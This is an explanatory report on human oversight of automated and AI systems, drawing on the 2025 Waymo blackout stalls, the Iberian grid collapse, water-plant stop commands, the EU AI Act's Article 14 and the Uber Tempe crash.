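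In answers to a state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals for the first few hours of the outage. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above usual, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for replies. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. The city's transport agency gave its own account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

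| What happened | Number | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars in the outage area between noon and 11 pm | 829 | Waymo |
| Stops of two minutes or more | 1,593 | Waymo |
| Cars that police, firefighters or other first responders moved | 2 | Waymo |
| The same | At least 4 | SFMTA |
| Incidents with driverless cars, 2 pm to midnight | 42, against 6 a week earlier | SFMTA |

Waymo's cars made more than 1,500 stops, an average of about two for each car in the area. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), give this figure as the number of stalled cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars.

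The 1,593 stops include cars held up by ordinary congestion as well as cars at dark signals. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Dividing the stops by the crossings would not give a failure rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many of the stops involved a request for confirmation.

Stopping is a sensible fallback for one car on a quiet street. It works much less well when hundreds of cars stop in the same district, because they block the people who might fix the problem, and sometimes one another. Two pilots who misread a mode on different flights don't usually get in each other's way, but these cars ran similar software and met the same unusual condition on the same evening, so they had trouble at the same time.

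### How one supervisor gets swamped

Suppose that one supervisor answers requests from 60 cars and that each answer takes her 30 seconds. On a normal day, each car asks about once an hour, at random. She is busy half the time, and the standard formula for such a queue gives the average wait before she starts on a request:

average wait = share of time busy × answer time / (2 × share of time free) = 0.5 × 30 / (2 × 0.5) = 15 seconds

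If the power fails and all 60 cars send requests at once, the total work is still 30 minutes, as in a normal hour, but the average car waits almost 15 minutes and the last one waits 29.5. Only the first three get an answer in under two minutes. A manager who tracked only the number of requests per hour would miss these delays.

To answer all 60 cars within two minutes, the company would need 15 supervisors. Each would have only two minutes of work in a normal hour, which is expensive and makes it hard to stay alert. Instead, one supervisor could tell every car in the district to treat dark signals as four-way stops without asking. That decision takes 30 seconds, but a mistake would affect all 60 cars.

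Waymo has chosen something close to the second remedy. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. A sudden rise in requests also sets off an internal alert. Waymo says it has improved staffing for major incidents, but it would not give numbers at a city hearing in March 2026.

KQED reports that Waymo employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 are on duty at any given time. If 70 is instead the total staff, split across three equal shifts, each operator on duty would cover nearly 130 vehicles.

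More staff might not be enough if they answer robotaxis' requests in the wrong order. Some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, Stanford's centre for internet law. An employee who treats each car separately might approve one while another is still blocking it.

Experts disagree about whether Waymo's cars need more human help or less. Missy Cummings, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that less human interference would be safer. He also said that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and that regulators were wrong to require one. CBS News reports that mobile service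 failed that evening and the cars lost contact with their base, but Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests.

Who is right depends partly on how often a remote employee stops a car from making a dangerous crossing, a figure Waymo's filing doesn't give. If it happens once in 50 requests, confirmation may be worth some congestion. Riggs has the better case for ordinary dark signals if it happens once in 50,000, though Cummings would still be right that a stuck car needs someone to call.

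### Who could move a stalled car

When a driverless car is in their way, San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals, according to SFMTA. If that fails, they try to reach the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company's employee can't move the car remotely, the company may release it so that firefighters can move it themselves. The firefighters are in charge of the emergency scene, but they may have to spend time on all three steps before they can control the car.

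At 5:32 pm on the night of the outage, firefighters set off for a burning building in Chinatown. The city messaged driverless-car companies twice, five minutes apart, to avoid the area, but a Waymo car still blocked one of the fire crews. A dispatcher called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53. The mayor was also texting Waymo's chief executive about a fire truck stuck on the same street, as Mass Transit (2026) reported. Elsewhere in the city, a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

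Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that evening, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. The size of the blackout doesn't fully explain the poor response, because during an earlier emergency, in June 2025, Waymo also failed to respond effectively to five calls until the mayor sent a text. Relying on the mayor to step in is a poor substitute for an agreed chain of command, especially in an earthquake that cuts off the mayor too.

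Cockpit studies leave out people who suffer from a delay but can't even ask the machine to move, a group that matters a great deal in a city. Pilots are on the aircraft, so their own bad decisions endanger them. The patient waiting for that ambulance had no part in controlling the car, and the remote employees who could have moved it were in no danger.

San Francisco had little formal power over the fleet. The California Public Utilities Commission's (CPUC) proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the cars and the commission licenses the passenger service. SFMTA asked the commission to make disaster planning an early priority and to require companies to test their plans with local agencies. In reply to the commission's questions, Waymo said the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that these proceedings should address.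 The proposed decision deals with other matters, including permits and airports.

Under new DMV rules described in Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*, local emergency officials can now order driverless cars out of an area, and a company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. First responders must also have a communication link with a 30-second response time. California is phasing in some of the new rules. These two requirements give the city an override it lacked in December, although ordering a car to leave doesn't help if the street is jammed.

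State regulators can restrict a whole fleet at once. In November 2026, for reasons unrelated to the outage, the DMV banned Waymo's cars from freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, as Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports. Three months earlier, the Public Utilities Commission had given Waymo permission to expand its service to 18 counties, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026).

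### Two hours, then 24 seconds

The San Francisco blackout gave people hours to act. The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began slowly too, but its last stage took less than half a minute. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel's leaders came from unaffected grid operators in Austria and Hungary, but its members included experts from the Spanish and Portuguese operators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* identifies a combination of causes.

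The problem was too much voltage. Long power lines tend to raise the voltage when they carry little power. Grid operators counteract this with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Many generators can also absorb it. The timings below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and the last column is an inference from them.

| Time | What happened | Time for a person to act |
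|---|---|---|
| From 10:30 | Voltage began to vary significantly | About two hours |
| Before 12:32 | Operators damped swings of power across the grid, which also raised the voltage | Minutes |
| 12:32 | About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected | Too little to switch on the rest by hand |
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada | None |
| 12:33:16 and 12:33:17 | Generators supplying another 1,655 megawatts disconnected | None |
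| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe | None |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected | None |

Operators had final authority over the reactors, which they switched by hand. They had disconnected some of them earlier because the voltage was too low during the swings. When the voltage rose, they needed the reactors back, and reconnecting them by hand took longer than the time they had left. Each step was a reasonable response to the immediate problem, but together the steps left less protection against the next one.

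At 12:32:57, authority passed to protective devices whose settings engineers had chosen long before. These devices disconnect a generator when the voltage gets too high, to protect its equipment. Unlike an airliner's stall protection, which doesn't push other aircraft towards a stall, this can spread the problem. If the generator was absorbing reactive power, disconnecting it raises the voltage for its neighbours and may make them disconnect too.

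The panel found that many protection settings departed from the requirements or didn't suit the grid's needs. Spain also let voltage on its main lines reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, leaving little margin before generators disconnected. Many renewable generators absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they didn't respond to voltage changes. Some small generators, such as solar panels on houses, also disconnected, so whoever had configured those household devices held part of the authority over the Iberian grid.

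Spain and Portugal had an automatic defence that cut off customers as the grid began to fail. It worked as designed, but its designers had not planned for the high voltage in this failure. Cutting demand helps when there is too little generation, but it was the wrong remedy here because it reduces the load on the lines and can push the voltage up further.

None of this involved AI, and automatic reactors alone might not have prevented the blackout, because the panel found several causes that reinforced one another. Among other measures, the panel recommended voltage control that responds as conditions change and a defence plan that can handle fast voltage changes, both of which would give machines more authority in the final seconds before a blackout.

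### AI in the grid control room

Grid operators have mostly begun with AI that gives advice. With the GridOptions tool, for example, control-room staff choose among the suggestions. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of Genie, software that uses generative AI to search and analyse reports of equipment outages. A mistake in such an analysis can mislead an operator, but it doesn't directly open a circuit breaker.

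Some systems act without approval. The French operator RTE has been installing local controllers that relieve overloaded lines by limiting wind farm output or changing how lines connect. These controllers calculate what to do from a model of the local network, so they are closer to conventional automation than to a learned controller.

In North America, a grid operator who orders a switching action by voice must hear the other person repeat the order and then confirm that the repetition was correct. The company that receives the order can refuse only if carrying it out is physically impossible or would break safety, equipment or legal limits. AI could draft the order, but a certified operator would normally have to issue it.

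This procedure suits decisions like those Spanish operators faced at 10:30, but it would have been useless at 12:33:16, a second before the next group of generators disconnected. An AI adviser might have warned operators earlier that morning that they were running out of reactors, but there is no evidence that an existing one would have. The event was the first of its kind in Europe, so a system trained on past European blackouts would have had no examples of it to learn from.

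### When an operator says stop

A stop command can also fail because the machine still has tasks to finish. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, but SFMTA received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 pm. Waymo's incident response manager, Sam Cooper, told city officials that the company had not immediately cancelled trips in progress because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

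Water utilities could face a similar problem with AI agents that plan several steps ahead. The Water Online opinion column *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* (2026) proposes the rule in its title and discusses Charlotte Water, a North Carolina utility that involved its employees in drawing up an AI framework. The column offers advice about a risk, and there are still too few public records of AI agents running water plants to show how often the problem occurs.

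Swimming pools offer an example with much simpler equipment. US health investigators have described accidents in which a pool's circulation pump stopped but the acid and chlorine feed pumps, which depend on it, kept running. The chemicals collected in the pipes, and when circulation restarted, chlorine gas came out among the swimmers.

At the hypothetical water plant, an agent's unfinished work could include tasks still in its own plan, commands that the pump's controller has accepted but not yet carried out, and physical actions already under way. Switching off the agent removes only the planned tasks. If the agent has already scheduled the pump to raise the dose at 2:15, the pump may still do so after the operator stops the agent at 2:10.

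But cancelling everything can be dangerous too. Suppose these tasks are pending when she presses stop at 2:10.

| Pending task | If the software cancels it | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the chlorine dose at 2:15 | The dose stays where it is | Cancel it and let the operator decide |
| Close a drain valve that the agent opened at 2:00 | The tank keeps draining | Finish it |
| Keep filling a hilltop tank until 3:00 | Homes and fire hydrants may lose pressure by evening | Continue under ordinary controls |

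The rule that a stop must reach every pending task should therefore mean that the software deals with each one, not that it cancels them all. No single fallback state suits the whole plant. Shutting down every pump, for example, can let the pressure in the mains fall far enough for dirty groundwater to leak in. A utility would have to choose a response for each task before the agent starts work, then press stop at different points in a simulated run of the plan to check that the valves and pumps end up in the states the operator expects.

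## What laws and standards require of human oversight

The European Union will soon require some AI systems to have a stop command that leaves equipment in a safe condition. The requirement comes from the AI Act, the general law on AI that the EU adopted in 2024. Apart from outright bans, the Act's strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, and Article 14 requires the companies that build them to make effective human oversight possible. The US rule that gives a pilot final authority puts no such duty on the aircraft's manufacturer.

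The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* allows the builder of an AI system (the "provider") to design oversight into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"). The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't give people final authority in every conflict, because providers have to enable each oversight power only "as appropriate and proportionate". If a camera system stops a factory robot whenever someone enters its cell, a literal reading of the power to override would let an operator keep the robot moving. The provider could reasonably refuse to allow this, given what happened when operators at the Bayer plant bypassed a safeguard.

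### Five powers, and whether people can use them

Clause (a) of the fourth paragraph requires that overseers be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies. Overseers usually have time to learn the system's abilities and limits before a shift starts, but the information is harder to get. Even trained pilots had gaps in their knowledge of an autopilot built from written rules, and the maker of a learned controller may not know exactly where its limits are.

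Under clause (b), overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but awareness may not protect them. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* argues that many people trust machines even when warned not to, and cites a Volvo experiment in which almost 30% of people let a partly self-driving car hit an object in the road. An inspector can check that a manual contains a warning, but not whether an operator remembers it on the job. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, argues that regulators will struggle to enforce the awareness requirement, and that the focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias.

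Clause (c) is about interpreting the output correctly with the tools available. Correct interpretation doesn't help if the analyser is fouled, and the clause doesn't mention a second measurement.

Clause (d) comes closest to giving overseers final authority. In any particular situation, they must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They can easily disregard advice if nothing happens until they accept it, but they may be unable to reverse an action such as giving a dose of insulin. They may also be unsure whether they are allowed to intervene, as some operators were at JSR's distillation column. Article 26 should help, because it requires deployers to give overseers their authority in advance.

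Clause (e) adds the power to intervene, or to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Using this power usually takes the least skill, and designers must work out what the safe state is before they sell the system. It is obvious for a fenced robot, but a ventilator has to switch to a simpler mode, with staff at the bedside, when its AI is stopped.

Article 14 sets no minimum time for any of this and no limit on how many systems one person may oversee. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A water company could therefore put one trained and authorised operator in charge of three plants at night, and a regulator or court would have to decide whether her oversight was "effective".

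*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to check such claims. The water plant would probably pass a checklist because it has a manual, a warning, a readable screen and a stop button, but it might fail a night-time test in which the analyser gives a false reading.

### Which systems the duties cover, and from when

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so they won't move automatically if the standards are late again.

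| AI system | How the law treats it | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights, or monitors water pressure | Safety component of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Ranks emergency calls or emergency patients | Access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Controls an insulin pump or ventilator | Medical device, if it needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
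| Stops a factory robot when a person comes near | Machinery, under separate rules | By 2 August 2028, through those rules |
| Drives a taxi or helps fly an airliner | Vehicle or aviation law | When regulators write matching rules |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies a product's AI as high-risk only if the product is of a kind that needs third-party assessment and the AI is either the product itself or a safety component of it. EU medical device rules put closed-loop treatment systems in their highest risk class, so an AI-controlled insulin pump should qualify as high-risk.

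For cities, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples. AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, but software that only analyses traffic flow is not. A tool that warns grid operators of a coming outage is also not high-risk, partly because a false warning doesn't cause an outage. That reasoning doesn't account for missed warnings. Operators who have come to depend on the tool may assume that no warning means no outage is coming, which is the kind of over-reliance clause (b) is meant to address.

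Lawyers could argue either side of whether a learned chlorine controller is a safety component under the Act, and none of the draft examples is such a controller. Its failure could poison people, which fits the Act's definition. But the Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that the infrastructure can function without, and the plant can't run without dosing.

Older systems may never have to meet the new duties. If a provider sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city's traffic signals therefore have a deadline, but a private factory could keep an older controller indefinitely. It isn't clear whether retraining a controller counts as a significant change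 in design.

### Machines that keep learning

The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027. It has specific requirements for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour", such as those that change through machine learning:

- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.
- Its safety functions must stay within limits that the manufacturer set in the risk assessment, even while it learns.
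- It must record data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year.

Where relevant, the machine must communicate to operators what it is going to do and why. If machine learning performs a safety function, an outside body must assess it before sale.

These requirements are more concrete than those in Article 14. The manufacturer sets a protective limit on the machine, and the machine can learn only within that limit, so safety depends less on someone noticing that its behaviour has changed.

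The Regulation also defines the supervisor's authority over self-driving mobile machines. The supervisor may stop or start the machine remotely, or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not operate while the supervision function is off. San Francisco's firefighters would have benefited from a remote link like this, although a machine that stops whenever it loses supervision can still block a street.

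The 2026 amendment to the AI Act removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 14. Only a few of the Act's provisions still apply to machinery, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For up to 18 months before then, robot makers will have to meet the Regulation's rules on learning machines but will not have to provide the fuller set of oversight powers listed in the AI Act.

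### Standards for handing over control

ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, is a voluntary specification that covers how control is handed over. It divides a transfer into two actions. One party releases the points where commands enter the system, such as a switch or a software function, and another takes them over, possibly with a confirmation. The specification also recommends that engineers make the system's state observable, account for the resources a transfer uses, and plan how the system will respond to uncertainty during the transfer.

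By that description, the transfer of control in the 2013 San Francisco crash was incomplete, because the autothrottle released control of the speed and nobody took it over. At the water plant, the controller could keep dosing until the operator confirms that she has control, unless the controller is faulty. The specification is a general framework, so the time allowed for the transfer must be based on the plant's tank volume and valve delays.

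Standards with more legal weight are still in preparation. If a provider follows a harmonised European standard, regulators presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements of the AI Act. European standards bodies have been drafting one such standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. ISO and IEC have also been working on ISO/IEC 42105, a guidance document specifically about human oversight.

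The people who write these standards may decide in practice whether an overseer has ten seconds or ten minutes to act. Outsiders have had trouble following how the standards are written. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

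### Policies that assume too much of people

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 oversight policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see oversight as a cure-all.

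Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review the justification and the evidence before an agency could use the algorithm.

His first claim is too broad, because people with final authority did better than the AI at some tasks and worse at others, and one Lion Air crew overruled MCAS in time. But his proposal doesn't depend on that claim. When results vary this much, anyone who relies on a human check should have to show that it works in that particular system. The FDA already recommends something similar for closed-loop medical devices.

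### The person who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish's "moral crumple zone" (2019) describes what can happen when nobody has shown that. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the nearest human may take the blame, which protects the system and its makers. Elish writes that this person "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities", as quoted in The Straits Times.

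A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how responsibility and authority can rest with different parties. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary, but US investigators found that her phone had distracted her.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her previous path each time. When it identified an emergency, it waited one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

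The car was travelling at about 19 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 55 metres to stop, so she must notice the danger about 2.9 seconds before impact. Police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. A driver who relied on the alarm would have had only 4 metres in which to stop. Vasquez therefore had effective authority only while she watched the road. Uber had recently stopped putting a second person in the car to help.

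| | What they could control | Criminal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Steering and brakes, if she saw the danger herself | Pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, with three years' probation |
| Uber | The alarm, the braking delay, staffing and supervision of drivers | Prosecutors found no basis for charges in 2019 |

Vasquez was partly to blame, because watching the road was her job and she could have done it. But Uber had made a stranger's life depend on one person staying alert through long, uneventful drives. Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family, so it did not escape all responsibility. The car had working controls that let a person override or stop it, as clauses (d) and (e) would require, but they did not help Herzberg.

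### Why name a human decision-maker at all

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes several roles for a person in charge besides improving accuracy, such as giving reasons for a decision, treating those affected with dignity and being accountable for the result. It calls on lawmakers to specify which role they intend the person to fill, because someone well placed for one may be useless for another.

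Suppose an adaptive signal makes drivers on a side street wait an extra minute every morning. Even if a traffic engineer could not choose better timings than the software, residents could ask her why their street comes last and press her to change the priorities. If she refuses, they can complain to the officials who employ her. This accountability is a good reason to give a person authority over repeated decisions, because later ones can be changed. It is a weaker reason when the decision is a single irreversible dose, since an explanation comes too late for that patient, though it may still protect the next patient.

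The AI Act offers residents little help with such a challenge. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but it excludes critical infrastructure, including road traffic and the supply of water and electricity.

Naming the wrong person would also recreate the moral crumple zone, where an operator is blamed for a failure she had little control over. Accountability works better when it includes the people who can change the settings, the staffing or the controller, as well as the person at the screen. If too much chlorine enters the city's water at night, the operator should answer for how she handled the alarms she had time for, but the manager who assigned her three plants should answer for any alarms she couldn't get to.
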